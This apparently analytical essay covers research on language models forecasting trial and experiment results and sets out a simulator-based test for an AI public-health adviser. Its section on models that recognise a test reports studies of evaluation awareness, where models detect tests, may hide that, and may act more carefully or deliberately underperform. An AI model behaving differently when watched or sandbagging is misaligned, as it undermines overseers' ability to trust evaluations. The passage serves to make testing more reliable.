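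A trial provides less complete answers than a simulator because researchers cannot rerun the same patient with a different treatment, so they never observe individual counterfactuals. Even the average effect is uncertain. If the hospital ran a trial with 100 patients in each group, and 65% recovered with treatment and 55% without it, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about −3 to +23 percentage points. One adviser's forecast of no effect and another's forecast of 20 points would both be consistent with that result.

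### Hiding the drug from the forecaster

A model can predict trial results fairly well without using any information about the drug, because some diseases respond to treatment more than others and a new drug is more likely to beat a placebo than to beat an established treatment. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) measures how much a forecast depends on the treatment itself.

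The test uses 7,207 trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. These provide 9,996 contrasts, each a treated group's result minus a comparison group's result. An early version often compared the wrong groups, such as two doses of the same drug, and only 76 of 100 sampled contrasts were valid. After corrections, 96 of 100 were valid.

Each model makes two forecasts for every contrast. For the first, it reads the registered protocol. For the second, the intervention-blind control, Koyun removes everything that identifies the treatment but leaves in the disease, the outcome measure, the eligibility rules, the trial design and the type of comparison. Interventional skill is the share of the blind forecast's squared error that disappears when the model knows the treatment:

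interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown) / (mean squared error with it hidden).

For example, two trials in the same disease might test one drug that raises recovery by 20 points and another that does nothing. A model blind to the drugs' names might forecast 10 points for both, for a mean squared error of 100. If seeing the names moved its forecasts to 11 and 9, each error would fall to 9 points, the mean squared error would be 81, and the interventional skill would be 0.19. A model that ignored the names would score 0, and one whose forecasts got worse with the names would score below 0.

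The table shows results for 878 contrasts with yes-or-no outcomes, such as recovery, that appeared on the registry in 2023 or later. The middle columns give the share of squared error that each model removes compared with always forecasting the average effect.

| Model | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
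| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Conventional model trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |

Claude Sonnet 5 achieves about four-fifths of its improvement without knowing the treatment. Koyun puts the share at two-thirds, but these figures do not support that. The conventional model does worse when it knows the treatment. Without the control, all four models would appear to predict treatment effects.

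Because the trials' own results vary randomly, Claude Sonnet 5 could reach an interventional skill of at most about 0.82, so its skill of 0.20 is modest. Koyun writes that skill rises in proportion to scale, but three language models are too few to establish this. Claude Sonnet 5 is also newer than the other two, so its size may not explain the difference in skill.

The censored protocols used for the blind forecasts still contain clues about the treatment. From them, Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the class of drug correctly 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, and the exact drug 21% of the time. For example, a trial that admits only colitis patients who have never taken a biologic drug is probably testing an advanced therapy. Koyun therefore calls interventional skill a conservative lower bound on what the treatment contributes to the forecast.

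### An allergy pill in a heart trial

Koyun also changed the treatment in Claude Sonnet 5's prompts. Swapping the two groups reversed the forecast's sign in 86% of cases, as it should. Koyun then replaced the real treatment with an unrelated drug. Trials of heart and metabolic disease got loratadine, an allergy pill, and the others got ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol. In placebo-controlled trials, this reduced the predicted effect by an average of 7 points. The forecasts' squared error against the real results was 87% higher than with the treatment hidden, as we would expect if the model uses the drug's name to make its forecasts.

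However, the model's forecasts did not change enough when the trial drug was replaced with one that should do nothing. Koyun had specified in advance that the slope relating the new forecasts to the old ones in placebo-controlled trials should be below 0.5, but it was 0.59. Where the model had originally predicted a much larger effect in one trial than in another, more than half of that difference apparently remained after the drugs in both were replaced.

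These tests do not rule out memorisation. If a model was trained on a trial's results, it may need the drug's name to recall them, and hiding or changing the name would then make its forecast worse. Memorisation would therefore look like interventional skill, so Koyun's figure is a lower bound only if the model was not trained on the results.

The best check for memorisation uses trials that finished after a model's training data ended. There were none for Claude Sonnet 5, only five contrasts for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 217 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model whose knowledge ends in December 2023. Llama's interventional skill was 0.01 on these contrasts and 0.10 on the rest. Memorisation could explain the difference, but so could chance, because the interval for the 0.01 runs from −0.10 to 0.12. The best model's skill of 0.20 has not been checked this way.

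All three models were also overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5's 90% intervals contained the trial's result 70% of the time, and the smaller models' intervals about 60%. Forecasts with narrower intervals still tended to be more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5's average error was 4 points on the quarter of forecasts with the narrowest intervals, compared with 10 points overall.

### Early successes in social science

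*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 American participants. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition, and the difference between conditions was its predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read, it was 0.90. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 predicted the results of one large behavioural experiment about as well as 119 experts did. The correlations were 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

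Correlation doesn't measure whether forecasts get the size of effects right. Forecasts of 4, 8 and 12 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, so they would identify the best of three campaigns. But a ministry that used them to decide whether any campaign was worth its cost would expect four times the real benefit. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) cites several studies in which simulated participants made this kind of error, giving the right direction or ranking of effects but exaggerating their size.

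Models also have more trouble with interactions, in which an effect depends on a second factor, such as a person's age. *The AI interviewer* describes a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The study reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which a government needs to know to target a policy.

Li and Ji tested whether models that give realistic answers also predict treatment effects accurately. They used three small, older models to simulate the participants in a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were about the same as those of two regressions fitted to human responses, but their errors in predicting treatment effects were twice as large as the regressions' (about 9 points compared with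 4). Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

A simulation can give more realistic answers and still predict a treatment effect less accurately, because the effect is a difference between two averages. If the true averages are 50 without a message and 54 with it, a simulation that gives 60 and 64 is 10 points too high on both but gets the effect exactly right. One that gives 52 and 52 is much closer to the true averages but shows no effect. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic individual answers, the error in the effects increased in eight of nine comparisons.

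The models did worst at predicting actual behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among simulated ones, depending on the prompt. The models therefore seem to overestimate how likely people are to act once persuaded.

### Paying people to get vaccinated

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) examined real behaviour in two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, some of the 8,286 participants were offered 200 kronor, about $24, to get a first dose, while others received nudges or no reminders. In rural Ghana, villages saw a video that offered about $3, about $10 or no money. Official records showed who got vaccinated. Batistoni and colleagues registered their models, prompts and measures before running the study.

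They set aside 20% of each trial as a pilot and scored the forecasts against another 60%. They tested GPT-4o only as released. They tested four open models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, in four versions: as released, fine-tuned on 87,680 records from related experiments and surveys, fine-tuned on the pilot, and fine-tuned on both. The table gives the effect of each payment on vaccination in percentage points, with the range across the four open models.

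| | Sweden, $24 | Ghana, $3 | Ghana, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 4.7 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| Pilot's own estimate | 2.6 | 22.4 | −6.9 |
| Models as released | 0.2 to 8.4 | −39.2 to 11.2 | −36.1 to 9.5 |
| Tuned on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | −13.0 to 13.5 | −14.8 to 11.3 |
| Tuned on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 6.6 | −5.4 to 3.4 |
| Tuned on both | 0.9 to 4.1 | 3.5 to 10.7 | −1.6 to 5.3 |

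The models did not learn the effect of a payment from the related studies, which contained only two cash incentives with an observed behaviour as the outcome, one of them spoiled by a labelling error. Fine-tuning on the pilot brought most of the simulated vaccination rates close to the real ones, but the models mainly reproduced the pilot's results, including its chance errors. In Ghana they learned which of the pilot's villages had high vaccination rates, which helped little in predicting the rates in other villages.

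The pilot-tuned models had an average error of 2.3 to 3.0 points across the five Swedish treatments. Using the pilot's estimates as forecasts gave an error of 1.7 points, and predicting no effect for every treatment gave 2.3. These comparisons were not part of the registered plan, but they are the most useful in the study because they show that the trials were too small to distinguish a good forecast from an uninformed one. Sampling variation alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana.

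Two forecasts were much better, but both may have come from memory. GPT-4o put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which matches the published estimate for the whole trial rather than the 4.7 points among the people used for scoring. Qwen3 32B, as released, got the effect of the Ghanaian payments almost right. Both models are newer than the published trials. Training on a paper doesn't guarantee recall, though, since the Swedish paper is in OLMo 2's training data and the OLMo 2 models did not reproduce its results.

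Kolluri, Wu and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using far more data. Training on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments helped a model predict the distribution of answers in studies it had not seen. However, Li and Ji found this kind of success to be a poor guide to treatment effects.

Inaccurate forecasts can still make a trial's estimate more precise. Suppose researchers know whether 200 people in one group got vaccinated, and have a model's predictions for those 200 and for 600 more. Of the 200, 40% got vaccinated, but the model predicted 50%. It predicts 54% for the other 600, so the corrected estimate is 40 + (54 − 50) = 44%. The subtraction cancels the model's 10-point overestimate. In practice, researchers apply only part of the correction if the predictions are poor. Ruan, Ma and colleagues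 (2025) prove in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* that their version of this method stays valid however biased the model is.

In Sweden the gain was equivalent to adding up to 15% more participants, or about 250 people. Four questions about attitudes to vaccines provided nearly all of it, and an ordinary regression on those four answers did about as well. There was no detectable gain in Ghana. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that measuring the same number of people across more villages would have reduced the uncertainty there by 31% to 41%.

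### Forecasts of results that came out later

The models in the vaccination study are old or small. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested much stronger models and found the best evidence so far that they can forecast real effects. The models read the plans that economists had registered before their studies and forecast the effects directly, without role-playing as the participants. Vivalt scored each model only on papers whose results first appeared after its training data ended.

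For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be $53 a month if incomes in a study had a standard deviation of $1,000 a month. Its mean squared error was 47% lower than if it had always forecast zero, and 39% lower than if it had forecast the average effect in the other papers. For five of the six models tested, the 80% intervals contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, so these models were much better calibrated than those in Koyun's test.

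The dates in Vivalt's study make memorisation unlikely, and dropping the most accurately forecast papers did not change the conclusion. But the study has no intervention-blind control, in which the model makes forecasts without being told the intervention. A model may know that trials in online shops rarely change how often visitors buy, and that lessons usually improve scores on a quiz about the lesson. It could then beat both simple benchmarks without understanding what makes one intervention work better than another. Koyun found that most of the apparent skill in medicine came from this kind of background knowledge. Rerunning Vivalt's questions with the interventions hidden would require only a second set of prompts, and would show how far the same is true in economics.

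### When the "truth" is another forecast

Many policies take effect everywhere at once, with no control group. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied five such changes to the fact-checking system of Weibo, a Chinese social network. In one of them, Weibo began paying users 5 to 50 yuan for approved corrections. For each change, models had to predict whether four measures of activity, such as the number of corrections per day, would rise, fall or stay stable over two periods, for a total of 40 questions.

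Fan and colleagues got the answers by fitting a statistical model to activity before each change and projecting it forward. Activity more than 20% above the projection counts as a rise. For example, if users submit 125 corrections a day, the right answer is "rise" if the projection was 100, but "stable" if it was 105, because 125 is then only 19% higher. If a news story brought in new users the same week, their activity would also count as part of the policy's effect. Fan and colleagues say they do not attribute the changes in activity to the policies.

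GPT-6 Astra got 67% of the answers right, compared with an average of 50% for 12 human forecasters and between 39% and 53% for three other models. This is a good result on questions that platform managers care about, but the 40 answers are not independent, because they come from only five changes. The models did badly when they had to set the parameters of a simulator that predicted activity day by day. The correlation between predicted and real activity, averaged over the five changes, was at most 0.16 for any model and measure, although this may be partly due to the simulator itself.

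### Predicting experiments on AI models

Experiments on AI training come closer than trials on patients to observing the same subject with and without a treatment. Researchers can train a model with the standard recipe, train it again with one change, and compare the two. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of such experiments in nine settings. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each change would improve performance.

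They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the changes in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. A separate blind control is unnecessary because all the changes in a setting start from the same recipe, so a forecaster who didn't know what the change was would have to give every one the same forecast.

In five settings, Claude Opus 5's rank correlation averaged 0.51 from general knowledge alone and 0.77 when the model could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In a separate comparison, records from other settings raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The model is unlikely to have memorised the results, because Wang and colleagues ran all the experiments themselves. More reasoning helped much less than more evidence. In one setting, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved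 the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level improved it to 0.89.

An effect found in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, variants of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, had mostly helped in other settings. A simple statistical method that looked up similar experiments therefore predicted that one variant would improve performance by 0.018 in a setting called Nanochat. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made performance worse by 0.036. Without seeing any records, Claude Opus 5 predicted that performance would worsen by 0.035.

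Wang and colleagues also measured regret, as in the simulated policy choices, but with real outcomes. The model picked three of 16 candidate changes, and its regret was the gain it lost by missing the best one. Records from the same setting reduced regret by an average of 58%, and records from other settings by 52%. The settings all involved small language models trained in broadly similar ways, so transferring between them is much easier than applying a lesson from Sweden to Ghana.

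### The trials that nobody can score

Real trials are more realistic than any simulator, but they only cover interventions that someone had the money and permission to assign at random. Researchers can randomise payments for vaccination, but they can hardly randomise a country's response to a pandemic. A simulator can generate thousands of such cases, whereas Vivalt's strictest test had 21 papers.

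Public results are also a selected group. According to Koyun, sponsors post results for only a minority of the trials that are due to report them. Vivalt could use 1,459 of 14,103 possible questions from 39 papers. Most of the others had no matching result in the paper. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and the results of such studies may be easier to forecast.

This kind of selection can make a poor adviser look good. For example, 40 of 100 trials might find a benefit and 60 find none, with 36 of the 40 published but only 18 of the 60. An adviser who always predicts a benefit would be right about 67% of the published trials but only 40% of all the trials.

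Batistoni and colleagues recommend registering forecasts before a trial begins. This would rule out memorisation, but nobody could score the forecasts for trials whose results are never reported.

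## Designing a simulator-based test for an AI adviser

Suppose a developer tells a county health officer that its AI adviser chose a good policy in 80% of simulated epidemics. For that score to justify relying on the adviser in a real epidemic, the officer would have to believe four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where it most often fails |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects causal reasoning, not shortcuts | Scores drop to guessing level without the essential information, and simple programs do badly | The generator's questions follow learnable patterns |
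| The skill carries over to other simulated worlds | Similar scores on simulators that other teams built | The adviser has learned one generator's style |
| Those worlds share the relevant mechanisms with the real one | Real outcomes under more than one policy | Real people respond to a policy differently |
| The adviser behaves in use as it did in the test | Records of real requests to the same version, with the same tools | The prompts differ, the developer updates the model, or the model recognises a test |

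Most simulator-based tests provide evidence for only the first two claims, and often little of it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine-learning conferences, warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can mislead policymakers as well as researchers.

An argument may fail even when there is good evidence for each of its claims. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an invented example from law. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a research tool. Both results could be right while a fifth of the final memos omit a controlling case, because neither study checked whether the tool finds the right cases. Reynolds recommends recording the system, the cases, the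 conditions, the outcome and the period for every study. If two studies differ on any of these, someone has to show that the difference does not matter.

### When an effect carries over to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, formally work out part of this problem for a researcher who has run an experiment in one population and can only observe another. An effect is transportable if the data from both, together with assumptions about how the populations differ, determine its value in the second.

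For example, a trial finds that a treatment raises recovery by 20 percentage points in people under 60 and by 5 points in older people. Half the people in the trial's city are under 60, so the average effect there is 12.5 points. In a second city, only a fifth are under 60. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, we can reweight by age:

effect in the new city = Σ (effect at each age in the trial) × (share of that age in the new city) = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points.

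Reweighting can go wrong if the trial recorded something that is only correlated with age. Pearl and Bareinboim use language skills as their example. Suppose that 80% of younger people and 20% of older people in the trial's city speak the local language fluently, and that fluency itself does not influence recovery. The effect is then 17 points among fluent speakers and 8 among the rest. If 65% of people in a new city are fluent, reweighting by fluency gives 13.9 points.

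That figure is probably wrong. If the new city has the same mix of ages as the first but its older residents are more often fluent, the true effect is 12.5 points. If fluency at each age is the same as in the first city but the new city is younger, three-quarters of its people are under 60 and the effect is 16.3 points. We can't tell these two cases apart from records of fluency alone. Reweighting also needs a different formula if the treatment changes the recorded variable, as a drug might change blood pressure.

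Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with an extra marker on each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Researchers assume that the mechanism of any unmarked variable is the same in both. If every variable is marked, the experiment doesn't help, and researchers can use only what the new population's own records determine.

A tester can draw the same diagram for a simulator and a real county. If the two differ only in their residents' ages, the tester can enter the county's ages into the simulator. But if people in the county respond to restrictions by a different rule, reweighting the simulator's results won't reveal that rule.

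### Specifying the test

A test for a public-health adviser could build on an exercise from 2020. Shea, Borchering and colleagues gave 16 modelling groups the same problem (*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, 2023). A typical American county of 100,000 people had closed its nonessential workplaces because of COVID-19 and had to choose when to reopen them. The groups' 17 models projected infections, deaths, hospital use and days of closure over the next six months under four policies.

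The tester should first write down the claim that a pass would support. That claim might be that this version of the adviser, with these tools, chooses well among these four policies for counties of 50,000 to 200,000 people in the first six months of a respiratory epidemic. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a benchmark average cannot be defensibly interpreted unless someone can justify the assumptions that connect the test to later use. Tests on plausible scenarios can support narrower claims, such as the one about counties.

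Next, separate teams build four simulators with different structures:

- one that tracks only the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, who never change their behaviour;
- one with age groups, in which people become more cautious as cases rise;
- one that follows individuals through households and workplaces;
- one in which people react to announcements and comply less each time the rules change.

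Governments already have simulators that differ in this way. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* draws on a study that simulated the same outbreak under five interventions, using four models of foot-and-mouth disease from planning work in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The adviser may run code and use simpler simulators, as in Yang and colleagues' test of MechSim, but it never has access to the four models used to score it.

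The tester keeps the generator private, as the 2016 causal inference competition did with its formulas. This conflicts with Poinsot and colleagues' advice to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce a synthetic experiment. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of worlds and questions in the test and how common each is, and to let an independent auditor inspect the code. The tester should also use each question only once, since a company that runs its model on its own servers can see every question it is sent.

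In each world, the adviser reads a report on the county and answers four kinds of question.

| Kind | Example | How the tester gets the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Among similar counties that closed workplaces, what share filled their hospitals? | Count the simulated records |
| Intervention | Which policy is best, and how many people will catch the disease under each? | Run every policy many times |
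| Counterfactual | This county reopened in May and 90 people died. How many would have died if it had stayed closed? | Rerun the same epidemic with the same noise |
| Unanswerable | Did closing workplaces reduce deaths in these counties, if nobody recorded how bad their outbreaks were beforehand? | Find two worlds that fit the records but have different effects |

Each unanswerable question is paired with a version that includes the missing information, so an adviser that always abstains will get one question in every pair wrong. A real health officer has to choose a policy even when its effect is unknown. The adviser should therefore be allowed to recommend a policy without estimating its effect, and the tester should score the recommendation separately from the answer about the effect.

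The tester also checks for shortcuts by repeating the intervention questions with essential information removed and requiring the adviser to guess. If letters replace the descriptions of the four policies and their order is random, the adviser should pick the best one about 25% of the time. A higher score means that the questions contain clues to their answers. A version that describes the policies but omits the county's data measures how well the adviser can do using general knowledge alone.

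Experts should try the questions before any model does. In the first round of Shea and colleagues' exercise, the groups disagreed widely on the number of days closed, even for the policy of staying closed throughout, partly because they started counting from different dates. After a discussion, they all agreed. A language model that misread a question in the same way would seem to have reasoned badly.

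### An objective that a simple rule cannot exploit

In the combined projections from Shea and colleagues, staying closed led to the fewest infections and reopening immediately led to the most. A score that counted only infections would therefore reward an adviser for always choosing the strictest policy.

The next table also includes the harm from closure. Its last three columns show each policy's total harm, measured in infections, if the government considers a day of closure as bad as 100, 200 or 300 infections.

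| Policy | Infections | Days closed | Cost at 100 | Cost at 200 | Cost at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 8,500 | 184 | **26,900** | 45,300 | 63,700 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of the peak | 16,400 | 129 | 29,300 | **42,200** | 55,100 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 26,000 | 96 | 35,600 | 45,200 | 54,800 |
| Reopen now | 48,100 | 0 | 48,100 | 48,100 | **48,100** |

The best policy, in bold, changes with the cost of closure. A program that always recommends staying closed has zero regret when that cost is 100, but a regret of 3,100 when it is 200 and 15,600 when it is 300. The tester should therefore vary the cost between worlds and state it in each question. An answer could pass if its regret is at most a tenth of the gap between the best and worst policies.

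The adviser also has to beat simple baselines, including random choice, always choosing the strictest policy, a rule that tightens restrictions as cases rise, and a plain average of the simpler simulators' predictions. If any questions have leaked, a small classifier trained on them is another useful baseline, as Clarke and colleagues recommend.

The adviser gives a 90% interval for the number of infections under each policy, because regret alone would not reveal overconfidence. Shea and colleagues found that the uncertainty from a single model was usually less than half that from all the models combined. An adviser that relied on one simulator would therefore probably give intervals that were too narrow, which the coverage score would show. The tester also reports how often the adviser answered unanswerable questions and how often it declined answerable ones.

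Finally, the tester checks the marking by submitting answers known to be correct. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) audits an agent benchmark using a method that depends on this kind of positive control. The method could not be applied to a second benchmark, because that benchmark's software offered no way to construct a correct final state for comparison.

### What 200 worlds buy

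If the adviser passes in 80% of 200 fresh worlds, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055,

so its true pass rate in worlds of this kind is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many worlds. Extra questions about the same world help less, because an adviser that misunderstands an epidemic will probably get several of them wrong together. If all five answers about a world are always right or wrong together, 200 questions about 40 worlds are worth only 40 independent ones, and the margin is 12.4 points.

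A test on 200 worlds can't rule out rare disasters, because an adviser that makes no catastrophic recommendation in them could still make one in up to about 1.5% of all such worlds. Reynolds gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a firm tolerates serious defects in at most 3% of a legal tool's memos. If one of 200 memos has a defect, the upper limit on the true rate is 2.35%, so the tool passes. If two do, the limit is 3.11% and the result is unresolved. The firm has to set these rules before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose a tolerance that the tool happens to meet.

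### Why the average is not enough

Suppose two advisers each face 200 worlds from every simulator and get these invented pass rates.

| Simulator | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | 80% | 95% |
| Individuals in households and workplaces | 81% | 90% |
| Age groups, with caution that rises with cases | 80% | 85% |
| People react to announcements and tire of changing rules | 79% | 50% |
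| Average | 80% | 80% |

An officer who saw only the averages would treat the advisers as equals, even though the second could be a poor choice if people in her county pay close attention to announcements. With the separate scores, she can give more weight to the simulators that best resemble her county, much as an analyst reweights a trial by age. This helps only if at least one simulator resembles her county reasonably well.

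The average is also less precise than it looks. For the second adviser, the margin of error is about 2.5 points if we care only about these four simulators, but about 32 points if we treat them as a sample of all the simulators that competent teams might have built. Running more worlds on the same four simulators would barely reduce the larger margin, so adding a fifth simulator would help more than running another thousand worlds.

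Changes within one simulator can also cancel out in an average. Reynolds cites a published dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The typical net change in a model's score was under one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, some up and others down. The tester should keep the result for every world so that a later user can check the results for the worlds most like her own county.

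### Simulators embody their builders' theories

Using several simulators helps if their builders' theories are wrong in different ways, but not if they share a mistake. The models in Shea and colleagues' exercise gave widely different estimates of the number of infections but largely similar rankings of the policies. This similarity, which Shea and colleagues had not expected, is somewhat reassuring, but it would be less so if it arose mainly because all the models were built on the assumption that closing workplaces greatly reduces contact between people.

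Real data can test some of these assumptions. Shea and colleagues found 84 counties of about the right size that had stayed closed. The median number of deaths there was 48, and half the counties had between 27 and 71. The combined projection had a median of 73, and its middle half ran from 12 to 228, so the real figures fell well within the projected range, but that range was very wide. Because all 84 counties had stayed closed, the comparison supports the forecast for that policy but not the estimated effect of reopening, which an adviser has to get right. Counties that reopened would provide better evidence, although they may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial of part of a policy would be better still.

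### Models that recognise a test

An adviser might recognise that a county is simulated and act differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

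Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so these figures may overstate how often models notice a test on their own. They may also understate it, because a model could hide what it had noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all of them. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

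An adviser that recognises a test could plausibly be more careful in it, or deliberately do worse, although recognising the test does not prove that its behaviour will change. Okumura's models nearly always warned about confounding when the question sounded academic but rarely when a manager wanted advice, and a health officer's requests will sound more like the manager's.

The tester can make the simulated requests resemble real ones by including untidy spreadsheets and incomplete emails, then use Li and colleagues' method to measure how easily the adviser can still tell the simulated requests from real ones. Li and colleagues recommend reporting this figure alongside the test score. It also helps to present the same decision once as an obvious exam and once as an ordinary request. If the adviser's recommendations differ, the score is a poor guide to real use, but if they match, the adviser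 may have recognised both versions as tests.

Evidence from real use is better. Before anyone relies on the adviser, the county could run it on real requests for a few months without acting on its answers. Nobody would know the best policy for those requests, but the tester could check whether the adviser abstains, warns about weak evidence and recommends strict measures about as often as it did in the simulator. Officials may also misread or ignore good advice, and only a study of people using the adviser can show whether they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that conditions in such studies often differ greatly from those in real use.

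### When failure is informative

The most serious objection is that a pass may give officials false confidence. Defenders of simulated tests can reply that a failure is still useful, because an adviser that cannot choose well in a simple, fully specified world is unlikely to choose well in a messier one. Fawkes and colleagues' theorem describes the same asymmetry in trials, which can refute estimates of how an effect varies between people but cannot in general confirm them.

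Failing the test may be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose half of all candidate advisers are good. Good ones pass the test 90% of the time, and bad ones pass 60% of the time by using shortcuts. A pass then raises the chance that an adviser is good from 50% to only 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. A county could therefore sensibly use the test to reject advisers, but require other evidence before trusting one.

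This reply depends on good advisers rarely failing. If wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording made good advisers fail as often as bad ones, a failure would leave the chance at 50%. Tests do have such faults. CLadder's answers contain errors, and CounterBench uses the word "causes" without defining it. A good adviser could also fail because the tester withheld tools it would normally have, or changed the world without any sign, as happened in two of the drone scenarios. If the simulator's theory of behaviour is badly wrong, an adviser might even fail because it knows how real people behave. Asking epidemiologists to take the test with the same information and tools would expose many of these problems, because if they fail too, the fault may lie with the test.

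An adviser may also genuinely fail at a skill that its job does not require. If it ranks policies well but cannot estimate how many people would have lived had a county closed earlier, it might still be useful to a health officer. It would be of little use to an inquiry into who was to blame for the deaths.
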